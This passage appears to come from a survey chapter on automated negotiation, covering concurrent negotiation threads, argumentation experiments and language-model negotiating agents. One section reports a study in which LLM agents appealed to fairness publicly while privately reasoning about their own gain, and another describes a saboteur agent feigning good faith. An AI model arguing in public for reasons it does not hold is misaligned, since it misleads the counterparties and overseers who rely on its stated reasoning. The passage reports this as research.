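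With three threads, the platform pays the extra dollar in 97% of orders. The higher cap brings 0.06 more acceptances per order, but an extra acceptance matters only if the other two sellers refuse, which happens 9% of the time, so the average gain is about $0.19. The other extra acceptances are surplus agreements and cost another $0.27. The total cost is about $1.25, so the platform should lower the cap instead.

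Xu and Zhu prove that this holds more generally. Let C(q) be the cap needed for an acceptance probability of q, and C′(q) its slope. At the best cap,

C(q) + C′(q) × S/[m(1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹] + δ[1/(1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹ − 1] = V + L.

For any fixed q, the left side increases or stays the same when m increases. It also increases with q, so q and the cap should be lower when there are more threads. The main condition is that each increase in q requires a price rise at least as large as the one before, as it does when prices are evenly spread. The table gives the best cap for different numbers of threads in the example.

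| Threads | Best cap | Probability of a deal | Average surplus agreements | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85.00 | 0.70 | 0 | $3.50 |
| 2 | $75.60 | 0.76 | 0.26 | $10.50 |
| 3 | $70.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | $14.20 |
| 8 | $61.40 | 0.87 | 0.95 | $18.50 |
| 20 | $55.60 | 0.91 | 1.33 | $11.70 |

Eight threads are best, though any number from six to ten earns at least $18. With twenty, the platform is slightly more likely to find a seller, but it spends too much on threads and surplus agreements.

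If a confirmation step let the platform drop surplus acceptances for free, as Bob can, δ would be zero, and the best plan in the example would be ten threads with a cap of about $62, for a profit of about $24.30. But sellers might be less willing to negotiate with a platform that often drops them, and Xu and Zhu include a seller's wasted effort among the costs that δ should cover.

### Simulations and the independence assumption

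Xu and Zhu built CANO, an optimiser that sets the number of threads and the cap together. They compared it with simpler rules in 1,944 market configurations, measuring how much each rule gained over cancelling the order immediately.

| Rule | Share of CANO's gain |
|---|---|
| One thread with the best cap | 61% |
| A thread for every seller with the best cap | 86% |
| A cap at the average minimum price | 73% |
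| A cap that each seller accepts with probability 0.8 | 44% |

CANO had to do at least as well as each rule in this comparison, because the rules only restrict choices that CANO makes freely using the same formula. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the ranking. Negotiating with every seller is often nearly as good as CANO's plan, but it becomes wasteful when there are many sellers.

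In one market with 20 sellers, CANO starts 14 threads, each with a 15% chance of success. The platform finds a seller for 90% of orders, but for 65% of orders at least two sellers accept. The formula predicts a profit of 0.519 per order, in units where the average minimum price is 1, and one million simulated orders averaged within 0.0004 of that prediction. The simulation used the same assumptions as the formula, so it can be used to check the calculation but not whether real sellers behave this way.

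Plans that assume sellers decide independently can earn much less if sellers' decisions are correlated, which may happen when they share a supplier or face the same shortage. When Xu and Zhu set the correlation between sellers to 0.7, CANO's plan earned 0.042 instead of 0.519. A planner that accounted for the correlation earned 0.169 by using 4 threads instead of 14 and raising each seller's chance of accepting from 15% to 36%. In the extreme case where all sellers have the same minimum price, the three-thread plan with a $71 cap would lose about $6.70 per order instead of earning $14.20, because the platform would get either three acceptances or none.

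A wider spread of minimum prices can raise or lower the buyer's profit. If the minimum prices in the example ranged from $45 to $105, with the same average, the best profit would fall from $3.50 to about $2.40 with one thread but rise from $14.20 to about $14.90 with three. Xu and Zhu prove that, for symmetric spreads like this one, a wider spread raises profit when the best q is below one half and lowers it when the best q is above one half. A buyer with several threads can look for unusually cheap sellers, while a buyer with only one has to pay enough to make acceptance likely.

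### Adding reasons to reservations

Nguyen and Jennings (2004) argued in *Coordinating multiple concurrent negotiations* that a good price from one seller should let a buyer negotiate more strongly with the others. CONAN does this by conceding less, without telling the other sellers about the better offer. An arguing agent could tell Alice that Tom is asking 800, so that she knows how far her price of 950 must fall.

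In Xu and Zhu's model, this message would have no effect, because a seller's minimum price is fixed and the platform always pays the cap. In a market with haggling, it could lower the price even without changing anyone's minimum. Suppose the sellers in the three-thread example who would accept $71 learn about each other and undercut one another until only one is left. The price then falls to the second-lowest minimum. Two sellers would accept in about 30% of orders, with an average saving of $7, and all three in about 7%, with an average saving of $10.40. Averaged over all orders, the platform would save about $2.90 per order.

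If one seller refuses $71 because the wholesale price has risen, the others probably face the same increase, so the platform should consider a higher cap instead of more threads. Xu and Zhu's platform sets the cap and the number of threads before it hears from any seller, so it could use a seller's reason only for later orders.

Alice may suspect that Bob has invented Tom's offer. If the marketplace let Bob show her a reservation, it could be evidence that the offer is real, because Tom would have to pay a penalty to back out.

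A reservation also keeps a deal available, which an argument can't do. The console buyer might convince the shop that he should have the second console, but the shop could still then sell it to the reseller. Resource safety wouldn't prevent this, since it counts the consoles the shop has, regardless of what the shop has promised. If the buyer had reserved both consoles with a 10% penalty, selling one to the reseller at the fixed price of $300 would cost the shop $30. The shop would do better to refuse the reseller, and the buyer would get both consoles for $600.

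## Experiments on when arguing helps

Amgoud and Vesic's theorem guarantees that some dialogue reaches an ideal solution if one exists, but it does not establish how often agents find such a dialogue or how many messages they send. To measure both, researchers have given simulated agents the same task with and without the ability to argue.

### Obligations in a simulated society

*Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues, 2009) simulates a market in which 30 agents hire each other. Each agent has 20 to 30 tasks. A task takes one time slot, requires a minimum level of one of three skills, and pays a reward that averages £1,000. Every agent has all three skills at random levels and looks for others that will do its tasks for less than the reward.

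The agents also have roles, such as student or supervisor. A relationship between two roles obliges an agent in one role to provide a skill to an agent in the other, or pay a penalty for refusing.

Obligations get some tasks done that the buyer's money alone would not. Suppose a buyer has a task worth £800 and will pay at most £799 for it. A seller with a free slot wants £1,000, so it refuses. But if the seller is obliged to provide the skill the task needs and would have to pay a £400 penalty for refusing, it takes the job, because accepting is worth £1,199 to it, the £799 payment plus the £400 penalty it avoids.

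Karunatillake and colleagues then hid some of the roles from the agents. A seller that doesn't know about its obligation values the same offer at £799 and turns it down. The buyer demands the £400 penalty, and the seller pays nothing because it knows of no reason to. A non-arguing buyer doesn't pursue the matter. An arguing buyer asks the seller to justify the payment, and each side states the roles and relationships behind its figure. One may dispute a premise ("You aren't my supervisor") or add one ("I'm also your project manager"). Once the mistake is corrected, the seller takes the obligation into account in later deals.

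### Missing knowledge and scarce obligations

Karunatillake and colleagues measured the number of messages and the agents' total earnings, averaged over 30 runs. Payments between agents cancel out, so total earnings equal the total rewards from completed tasks.

Both groups earned less as the researchers hid more roles, but the non-arguing agents' earnings fell faster. When agents started with 60% of the information about roles, the arguing agents ended with about 90%, while the others stayed at 60%. With half the information missing, the arguing agents also sent about 12% fewer negotiation messages than the non-arguing agents (294,322 compared with 335,424). The arguments themselves added only 0.2%, and a single argument about a role could shorten many later negotiations.

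Arguing made no difference when agents knew every role, because they had nothing to correct. It also made no difference when they knew none, because agents need to know enough to notice that they disagree. No buyer realised that a seller owed it anything, so none demanded a penalty and no argument began.

The benefit of arguing also shrank as Karunatillake and colleagues raised the number of roles from 3 to 20. An agent with many roles has many obligations to call on, so if a seller doesn't know about one of them, the buyer can often use another. With many roles, arguing brought a significant gain only when 80% to 90% of the information was missing.

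Karunatillake and colleagues take this to mean that arguing helps more when resources are scarce, and they report the same pattern in an earlier study. But the scarce resource in this experiment is obligations, not goods or money, so it doesn't test whether arguing is more useful in a shop with one console than in a shop with ten. The explanation might still apply there, since an argument that makes a deal possible is worth more when the agent has no other deal available.

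A more serious limitation is that the agents settled disputes using a built-in check that reported whether a disputed premise was true. Karunatillake and colleagues also tried versions in which the check often gave no answer, and arguing still came out ahead when the check failed 80% of the time. However, a failed check only left the dispute unresolved and never convinced an agent of something false, so these tests don't cover misleading arguments.

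### Asking early, hiding roles and trading claims

In the basic version, agents argued only after the talks had failed and the seller had paid too small a penalty. Karunatillake and colleagues compared this with two versions in which the buyer also asked why the seller had refused, in one after the buyer's last offer and in the other after its first. Agents earned about the same in all three versions, but asking after the first refusal took the fewest messages and the basic version took the most.

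When a seller explains its refusal, the buyer learns either that the seller lacks the skill or what price it would accept. In the example above, a seller that knows about the £400 penalty needs just over £600. A buyer that learns this after its first offer can offer £601 next instead of raising its price gradually.

The fairest test of timing compares asking first with asking last, because the buyer asks the same question in both. The saving over the basic version also has another cause, because agents in that version argue about penalties and never learn the seller's price. Sellers in this simulation could only accept or refuse, so they couldn't reveal their price through a counter-offer. Some of the saving may therefore come from learning the price rather than from hearing a reason.

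Agents don't always benefit from correcting each other's mistakes. For example, a supervisor might have a right to the thesis on time but owe the student corrections and funding. If the student doesn't know about the relationship, the supervisor may prefer not to mention it. When Karunatillake and colleagues let agents withhold such facts whenever they would lose more than they gained by disclosing them, total earnings fell slightly and the number of messages rose. The effect was largest when at least 70% of the information was missing.

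Totals can't show whether one agent gains by hiding its role while the others disclose theirs. If it does, self-interested agents would tend to do the same, and the experiments with full disclosure would overstate the benefits of arguing.

In the last set of experiments, agents could trade their claims on each other. Suppose a buyer has a task worth £600, and the seller would owe a £200 penalty for refusing it. The buyer's best offer is £599, which is worth £799 to the seller because accepting also avoids the penalty, but that isn't enough. The seller would also owe the buyer £300 for refusing to provide another skill, which the buyer doesn't need in that time slot. If they agree to move the £300 penalty to the skill the buyer does need, the offer is worth £1,099 and the seller accepts.

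| What agents could do | Tasks completed | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Argue after the first refusal | 61.5% | 112,164 |
| Also trade unneeded claims for the same time slot | 69.4% | about 100,800 |
| Also trade less important claims for later slots | 71.9% | about 96,700 |

Trading claims adds another issue to bargain over, much as the union did when it brought working hours into the pension talks, but it doesn't correct anyone's beliefs.

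### A production game with and without reasons

In *Argumentation- vs. Proposal-based Negotiation*, Först, Rettinger and Nickles tested arguments between just two agents. Each player makes products from resources of a single type, say black or white. Every round adds a random mix of resources to the player's queue and moves the ones at the front into production. A resource of the wrong type ruins an unfinished product. A player with a half-finished black product can save it by giving away the white resource at the front of the queue, which the other player may be able to use.

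Neither player can see the other's resources. Each starts by proposing the deal it likes best and works down its list. A player accepts the best offer it has received once it prefers that offer to every deal it has left to propose.

Players in the arguing group can also explain what is wrong with an offer by saying that a transfer is impossible ("I can't give you six whites, because I have only four") or unwanted ("I don't want four whites at all"). The other player then rules out every deal that includes that transfer.

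Suppose one player might give zero to five whites in return for zero to five blacks, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 possible deals. Rejecting a proposal without giving a reason eliminates one deal. The argument "I can't give you four whites or five" eliminates 12. Först and colleagues count each statement about a transfer as one unit of communication, so a proposal has two units, one for each direction. Rejecting the 12 deals individually would require proposals totalling 24 units, whereas the argument has two.

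The two groups played ten games of ten rounds with identical sequences of resources.

| | Offers only | Offers and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 66 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Average number of steps | 76 | 39 |
| Average units of communication | 113.1 | 44.0, including 12.9 for arguments |
| Deals still under consideration after ten steps | over 80% | under 20% |

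The arguing players also earned more rewards on average. They agreed more often and needed fewer messages, as agents did when Ramchurn and colleagues tested promised rewards.

Först and colleagues ran a third group in which a trusted mediator knew both players' resources and preferences and chose the deal for them. It used a standard solution from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal *o* that maximises

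(u₁(o) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(o) − u₂(d)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities and *d* is the outcome without a deal. If one deal would give the players gains of 1 and 5 and another would give them 3 and 3, the mediator chooses the second, because 9 is greater than 5. This group did best. The mediator serves as a benchmark for what players could achieve without private information, and arguing closed part of the gap.

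The offer-only players were a fairly weak baseline, however. If a player rejects deals with four, five and six whites, it probably can't spare four, but its opponent doesn't infer this. An offer-only agent that looked for such patterns might have done nearly as well as the arguing agents, but Först and colleagues didn't test one.

The arguments also only show the other player which deals to rule out, and never change how much a player wants a resource. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a critique is more informative than a bare "no", but it does not test whether arguments can improve an agent's preferences.

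### Revealing the goal behind a request

The players in that game explain what they won't trade but not what they are trying to make. In interest-based negotiation, an agent reveals the goal behind its request so that the other side can suggest another way to achieve it.

Suppose a customer will pay at most $200 for a console, and the shop won't sell one for less than $280. Under the monotonic concession protocol, their talks fail. But if the shop asks why he wants a console, he may say he wants to watch films on disc. The shop also has a disc player that it would sell for as little as $60. If being able to watch films is worth $200 to him, any price between $60 and $200 makes both of them better off, with a combined gain of $140.

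The shop could have found this deal by offering every product in turn, but knowing the customer's goal lets it skip almost all of them. The customer should be careful what else he reveals, though. If he says watching films is worth $200 to him, the shop can ask $199 for the disc player.

*An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) extended the monotonic concession protocol to let agents exchange information about their underlying interests and alternative ways to satisfy them. In simulations, this approach had advantages over concessions alone.

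The conditions were favourable, at least in a 2007 version of the study. According to the reading notes *49, An Empirical Study of Interest-Based Negotiation* (2009), it assumed two agents with accurate, shared knowledge and no overlap between their goals, their plans or the resources they needed. Because the knowledge is accurate, any suggested alternative works, so the customer never buys a disc player that can't play his discs. The assumption of no overlap excludes cases like the picture and the mirror, in which both agents needed the same nail. Revealing a goal may be riskier in such cases, because a competitor can also learn from it which resource to hold on to.

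### Arguing with a listener whose beliefs are uncertain

An agent with several reasons for an offer must choose which to send, and the best choice depends on what the listener already believes. In 2010, Hadidi, Dimopoulos and Moraitis published a protocol called argumentative alternating offers, in which agents take turns to lead. The leader defends its offers with arguments, and passes the turn when it can't defend an offer that the other agent has rejected. It argues from its own beliefs and learns about the other agent's beliefs only from the arguments it receives. Hadidi and colleagues added a model of the opponent in 2012, but it couldn't represent several possible versions of that opponent.

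Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2021), in *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles*, added the uncertain part. An agent's model of its opponent now has three components:

- The *fixed* part contains arguments and attacks that the agent is sure its opponent recognises.
- The *uncertain* part contains arguments the opponent may or may not have, attacks that may or may not exist, and conflicts in which the agent doesn't know which argument attacks which.
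- The *control* part contains the agent's own arguments that it can send to answer the opponent's objections.

If the agent settles every uncertainty one way or the other, it gets an ordinary Dung graph, which represents one possible *profile* of the opponent. The agent looks for arguments that work for every profile:

1. It chooses its best offer according to its own arguments.
2. It finds an argument for that offer that its opponent might accept. This needn't be the agent's own reason. A seller may want to sell a luxury car for the commission but recommend it for its smooth ride.
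3. If the opponent would accept this argument under every profile, the agent sends it with the offer.
4. Otherwise, the agent looks for control arguments that would make it acceptable under every profile, and sends those too.
5. If it can't find any, it tries another supporting argument. When it runs out, it drops the offer and passes the turn.

Dimopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with an abstract example, which could be the following car sale. The seller is sure that the customer recognises three arguments:

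- X: "Buy this car, because it has room for your family."
- B: "It costs more than I can pay at once."
- K: "This maker has a good safety record."

The seller doesn't know whether B would stop her from buying, since she may be happy to borrow. It also doesn't know whether she believes E, "Cars from outside Europe aren't safe." If she does, E attacks X and conflicts with K, but the seller doesn't know whether E attacks K, K attacks E, or both. That makes four possibilities for E (absent, or present with one of three patterns of attack) and two for B, so there are eight profiles.

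The seller has two control arguments. D, "You can pay in instalments", attacks B, and F, "It has five airbags", attacks E. The customer accepts X if it belongs to at least one *stable* set, meaning a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

| What the seller sends | Profiles in which the customer accepts X |
|---|---|
| X alone | 3 of 8 |
| X and the airbags | 4 of 8 |
| X and the instalments | 6 of 8 |
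| X, the airbags and the instalments | 8 of 8 |

The seller therefore sends both control arguments at once, without first asking the customer about her finances or her views on foreign cars. She could still refuse if the model left something out. In that case she must explain her refusal, and the seller moves the arguments and attacks in her reply into the fixed part of its model.

Checking each profile soon becomes impractical, because 20 uncertain arguments alone give more than a million profiles. Dimopoulos and colleagues instead express the search as a logical formula, "there is a set of control arguments such that, for every profile, there is a stable set containing X", and give it to a general-purpose solver.

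### What better arguments and better models achieved

Dimopoulos and colleagues ran more than 25,000 negotiations between agents with randomly generated arguments. Each agent had 40 arguments, six of which supported offers. The negotiations in the first row of the table had four offers to choose from, and those in the other two rows had six.

| What varied | Share of negotiations that ended in agreement |
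|---|---|
| Control arguments | 23% with none, 49% with three that attacked little, 78% with six that attacked a lot |
| Uncertainty about the opponent | 88% with none, 29% when half of the arguments and half of the attacks were uncertain |
| Arguments the agents had in common | 50% when they shared a quarter, 85% when they shared three quarters |

Uncertainty about attacks did more damage than uncertainty about arguments. Knowing which objections the customer finds decisive therefore matters more than knowing every objection she has heard. When opponents had extra arguments that were missing from the agent's model, half as many as the model contained, the agents still agreed in 42% to 78% of negotiations.

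The 23% comes from agents that still support their offers with reasons, even without control arguments, so the first row shows the value of being able to answer objections rather than the value of arguing at all. Dimopoulos and colleagues also generated the arguments in a way that helped the persuader, because only other control arguments could attack a control argument. The customer could not reply, for example, that airbags don't make a car safe. Giving an agent more arguments that are this hard to answer is almost bound to produce more agreements.

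The drop from 88% to 29% may be partly because the agents are too cautious. In the final step, an agent discards any offer that it can't defend under every profile, even if its actual opponent would accept. Suppose the seller can mention the airbags but can't offer instalments. It would persuade the customer in four of the eight profiles, yet it never offers her the car. She could propose the car herself, but she follows the same rule and may be unsure about the seller.

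This also creates a gap in the proof that the agents always reach an agreement if one is possible. The proof assumes that an argument the opponent would actually accept is acceptable under every profile. Dimopoulos and colleagues say their solver could look for arguments that work under as many profiles as possible, but they leave this for later work. An uncertain offer would often be worth making, since a refusal does little harm and reveals the customer's objection.

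### Honesty and the cost of an argument

Karunatillake and colleagues assume that agents don't deceive each other, and Först and colleagues' players believe whatever they hear. If an agent lied and was believed, its false argument could rule out as many deals as an honest one. In the production game, for example, a player with five spare whites could claim to have only two. Its opponent would then rule out every deal with three or more, and the liar would keep resources it might otherwise have had to trade.

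Dimopoulos and colleagues' agents add every argument they receive to their own stock. They can reject an argument if they know a good counterargument, but they don't consider whether the sender believes the argument. Withholding roles is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing dishonesty, and even this lowered the society's earnings.

The researchers also designed each task so that arguments could supply what the agents lacked, whether that was a hidden role, a private stock of resources or an answer to an objection. The results show how much arguing can help when agents lack such information, but not how often agents in real markets lack it. Karunatillake and colleagues found that agents with perfect knowledge gained nothing by arguing, which suggests that this frequency matters a great deal.

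Fewer messages don't necessarily mean less work, because an argument can take much longer to build and check than an offer. The figures from the production game give a rough limit. The arguing players used 31.1 units for proposals and 12.9 for arguments, against 113.1 for the players that only made offers. If one unit of argument costs *c* times as much as one unit of a proposal, arguing is cheaper as long as

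31.1 + 12.9c < 113.1,

so *c* must be below about 6.4. In Karunatillake and colleagues' market, the limit is much higher. If the extra 0.2% refers to the non-arguing agents' total, the arguing agents sent about 670 argument messages and saved about 41,100 others, so an argument could cost around 60 times as much as an ordinary message before the saving disappeared. Looking up a role is likely to stay well within that limit. A search through a million profiles for the right thing to say to one customer might not.

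## Agents that argue in ordinary language

In Dimopoulos and colleagues' car sale, the seller was unsure what the customer believed, but it had a list of the arguments she might know and the attacks that might hold between them. Agents built on language models argue in ordinary sentences and have no such list, so a program that applies Dung's theory to their negotiations must first identify the arguments and the conflicts between them.

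A message in ordinary language can be read in more than one way, and each reading puts a different attack in the graph. If a buyer writes, "$300 is a lot for a console with no disc drive," she may be wrong about the drive, in which case the seller should correct her, or she may be right and want a lower price. Even an agreement can be hard to recognise. In one test in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a program counted three failures among 30 free-text negotiations, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that two of the three had ended in a deal. In one of these, the agent had stated the split and written "ACCEPT", but not on a separate line as the program required.

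A message can also misstate its sender's views. Amgoud and Vesic's agents can send only arguments that at least one of them has, whereas a language model can write any sentence. Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents' public messages with their private reasoning, using another language model to flag cases where an agent appealed to fairness in public but reasoned privately about its own gain. With Google's models, sellers did this 9.3 percentage points more often than buyers. With Alibaba's Qwen models, buyers did it 8.7 points more often than sellers. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent lied, since a self-interested offer can also be fair.

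### From a negotiation log to a graph

*ArgRE*, from April 2026, builds a Dung graph out of a log of free-text negotiations. Its agents negotiate the requirements for a new piece of software, which compete for processing time, energy and money. Each of five agents defends one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or legal and ethical responsibility. The system works in five steps:

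1. The agents negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds. One makes a proposal, the other criticises it, and the first revises it.
2. A language model splits the log into arguments. It labels each one as a proposal, a critique or a refinement, and records who made it and why.
3. Fixed rules add the attacks within each pair's talks. A critique attacks the proposal it rejects. A refinement attacks the proposal it replaces and the critique it answers.
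4. A language model looks for conflicts between different pairs' talks, which the rules can't find. It compares the arguments that survived each negotiation and estimates how confident it is that carrying out one would make the other impossible or much harder. The system adds an attack if this confidence is at least 0.85.
5. The system computes the grounded set or the preferred sets, drops the critiques and keeps the remaining proposals and refinements as requirements. If there are several preferred sets, it can keep what they have in common or choose one by priority.

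In the main experiments, no conflict reached the threshold of 0.85, so step 4 added nothing. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5, the language model added 18 attacks in one design task and 9 in another. They didn't check how many of these were real conflicts. The rules in step 3 are mechanical, but they depend on the labels from step 2, so a critique loses if the language model wrongly decides that a refinement answers it.

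### How one inferred attack revives a withdrawn demand

The paper's main example is the perception system of a self-driving car. The safety agent wants to allow 500 milliseconds for combining and checking the sensor data, but the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds. The agents produce six arguments as they negotiate.

| | Agent | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Safety | Allow up to 500 ms | none |
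| a₂ | Efficiency | That is too slow, and the limit must be 30 ms | a₁ |
| a₃ | Safety | Use a 30 ms check in 95% of cases and a 500 ms check for anomalies | a₁, a₂ |
| a₄ | Efficiency | The fast check must cover 99%, the slow one must run in the background, and there must be a fallback | a₃ |
| a₅ | Safety | Do all of this | a₃, a₄ |
| a₆ | Efficiency | Agreed | a₂ |

Nothing attacks a₅ or a₆, so both enter the grounded set. Together they defeat a₂, a₃ and a₄, which removes every attacker of a₁, so a₁ enters too. The set then contains both the original 500 ms limit and the design that replaced it. The paper's text gives this result, {a₁, a₅, a₆}, but its figure shows {a₅, a₆}. The listed attacks support the text. The researchers treat a₁ as a record of the safety agent's original aim and rely on a later step to merge it into a₅.

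The withdrawn demand, a₁, comes back because a₆ attacks a₂, the critique. This is the only attack inferred from the text rather than supplied by the rules. Without it, a₂ has no undefeated attacker once a₅ defeats a₃, so it stands and keeps a₁ out. The grounded set is then {a₂, a₅, a₆}, and the system drops the critique, leaving a₅ and a₆.

Reinstating an argument when its attackers are defeated makes sense after a mistake has been corrected, like the one about the disc drive, but not when the argument is an offer that its sender has replaced. A simple fix is to let each refinement attack all earlier versions, so that a₅ also attacks a₁.

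### What the graph added

The researchers compared ArgRE with a version that uses the same agents but merges their proposals by priority, without a graph. They ran both three times on each of five design tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| | With the graph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| How well the output justifies each requirement (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 3.07 |
| Clauses of the relevant standards covered | 84.7% | 98.2% |
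| Similarity to the agents' initial requirements | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Running time | 140 seconds | 55 seconds |

Three people scored the justifications of 21 requirements. For ArgRE they saw the graph and a trace of each decision, but for the other version they saw only the final list, so a large gap between the two scores was almost certain. The scorers agreed only weakly, with a reliability of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The system could produce a complete trace for only 41% of the requirements it accepted.

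The researchers attribute the lower coverage mainly to intermediate versions that ArgRE discards. If a₃ satisfied a safety clause that a₅ doesn't repeat, that clause goes uncovered. The mix of attacks suggests that unanswered critiques also lower coverage. About 85% of attacks come from critiques, and only about 6% are refinements answering a critique. An unanswered critique has no attacker, so it always defeats its target, however poor the objection.

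The graphs contained no cycles until agents from different pairs could criticise each other's accepted proposals. In the car design, the efficiency agent's fast check then conflicted with the energy agent's limit on power. The grounded set, which is more cautious, excluded both. The preferred set with the higher priority included the fast check. Across all five tasks, grounded sets covered 78.3% of the clauses and preferred sets covered 86.2%.

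The agents argue with each other in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the graph and not the effect of arguing.

### Finding common ground without a negotiation

Argumentation can also help to find a deal before anyone negotiates. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, August 2026) proposed a method for mediators and human negotiators to find peace agreements that citizens on both sides of a conflict might accept.

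A peace agreement in this method is a set of clauses, each of which changes the status quo. A clause that a citizen endorses supports every agreement that includes it and attacks every agreement that leaves it out. A clause that the citizen opposes does the reverse. The citizen's reasons support or attack the clauses and each other. Every agreement starts with a score of 0.5, which supporting clauses raise and attacking clauses lower.

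In Cavatorta and Rago's example, the two clauses are a freeze on Israeli settlement building in the West Bank and official Palestinian recognition of Israel. A hypothetical Israeli wants only recognition, and a hypothetical Palestinian wants only the freeze.

| Agreement | Israeli's ranking | Palestinian's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 1 | 4 |
| Both clauses | 2 | 2 |
| Neither clause | 3 | 3 |
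| Settlement freeze only | 4 | 1 |

The two disagree about both clauses, but each prefers the package to the status quo because their reasons for the clause they want are stronger than their reasons against the other. Any argument that supports the package attacks the status quo, and vice versa, so Cavatorta and Rago require the two options' scores to add up to 1. If the package scores 0.55 for the Israeli, the status quo scores 0.45. If the Israeli's objections to the freeze were stronger than the case for recognition, the package would score below the status quo and the two would no longer have common ground.

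The method then merges the citizens' graphs into one that indicates which agreements both sides could accept. In preliminary experiments, Cavatorta and Rago applied the method to survey data from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, some of it retrieved by a language model.

ArgRE sorts the statements agents made to each other into accepted and rejected ones, whereas Cavatorta and Rago score every possible agreement based on what people believe. How a clause bears on an agreement follows from whether the citizen endorses the clause, so they don't need a language model to guess it. However, a citizen must either endorse a clause or not and can't be undecided, and each extra clause doubles the number of agreements.

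### What words add to offers

Most experiments with language-model negotiators measure whole agents, including their arithmetic, their offers and their choice of words. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between such agents. A buyer who knows the likely demand for a product and a seller who doesn't must agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. The product costs $30 to make and sells for $60, so their expected profits are

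buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T  and  seller: T − 30q,

where D is the demand and E[min(D, q)] is the average number of units the buyer will sell.

Suppose demand averages 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80. It will sell about 76 on average, because it sells fewer when demand is low but can't sell more than 80 when demand is high. Its expected revenue is about $4,560. A buyer that assumes it will sell all 80 expects $4,800, so it might agree to pay $4,700 and lose about $140 on average. Liang and Xu call a contract irrational if either side's expected profit is negative.

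In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. Irrational contracts made up 19.2% of the negotiations for the weakest group of models, 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Nearly all came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason before they answer. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Stronger models have since appeared, so the danger is mainly for firms that choose small models to save money.

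Liang and Xu then repeated these 2,160 negotiations without words, so that agents could only send numbers and accept or reject them. The agents still agreed 96.4% of the time and captured 92.8% of the surplus, so most of their success doesn't depend on what they write to each other. Words had a larger effect on how the agents split the surplus. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, the buyer's share was 41.9% with words and 51.3% without them, while for some of Google's models it shifted the other way. The comparison removes questions and pleasantries as well as arguments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of arguments. It also doesn't hold the offers fixed, since agents may make different ones when they can't explain themselves.

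Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, come closer to separating words from offers. They had 13 language models each bargain over a price with a simulated opponent. The opponent first sets its price by a formula, then picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure). A language model writes a message to match, but the message can't change the price.

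In some versions, the tone and posture hint at how tough the opponent really is. In matching versions, the simulator mutes these clues. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the clues were present, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, even though an ideal negotiator could ignore clues it had no use for. The loss was statistically clear for nine of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which captured the most surplus overall, had one of the two largest losses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages and bargaining badly under pressure. The loss shrank for all 11 models they tested with real products and public price information.

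Although the pricing rule in this experiment is fixed, the prices vary because the opponent responds to what the agent does. The experiment also tests tone rather than argument. The same simulator could test arguments directly by following one schedule of prices and attaching a true reason, a false reason or no reason to each price. Any difference in what the agents accepted at a given price would then come from the reasons.

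### Knowing whom to trust

An agent that can't verify an argument can still consider who is making it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tests whether this helps when one agent pretends to bargain in good faith but wants the talks to fail. Five agents, including the saboteur, negotiate over five issues with four options each. They take turns proposing a complete deal and explaining it, and a deal passes if four of the five accept. The same agents play 20 games in a row and rate each other's trustworthiness after each one.

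By the fifth game in the main setting, the agents correctly gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments. The table shows how often Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached agreement in a second setting, with one hard bargainer and three more flexible parties. The ranges cover three ways of calculating trust.

| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
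| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| The same scores, with advice on using them | 61.5% to 66.0% |
| Scores formed with the advice, and the advice | 58.0% to 68.5% |
| The advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| The advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

Scores alone did not help, although every game had a deal that all four honest parties could accept. Since the saboteur could vote against everything, each honest party in effect had a veto. Some used it to hold out for a better deal, even when they trusted the proposer. Others treated the saboteur's opposition as proof that the deal would fail. Once the honest parties also had the advice on how to act on their trust when proposing and voting, hard bargainers rejected fewer acceptable deals.

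The third row of the table uses the same scores as the second, so the difference between them shows the effect of the advice, but not of arguments, since the agents could still explain their proposals however they liked. Some of the gain may come from the advice itself, as agreement rose by 10 points even with random scores, though Sarker and colleagues couldn't distinguish that rise from chance. The benefit also depends on the model, as Gemini-2.5-Flash gained at most 16 points over having no scores, compared with 23 for Grok.

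A high agreement rate can also reflect agents accepting deals they should reject. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its minimum, was 67.8%.

### Letting the model talk and checking the deal outside it

Because language models make mistakes, a designer can deny them direct control over money or goods. The models can negotiate in free text, but a deal takes effect only if it is in a structured format and passes a separate program's checks.

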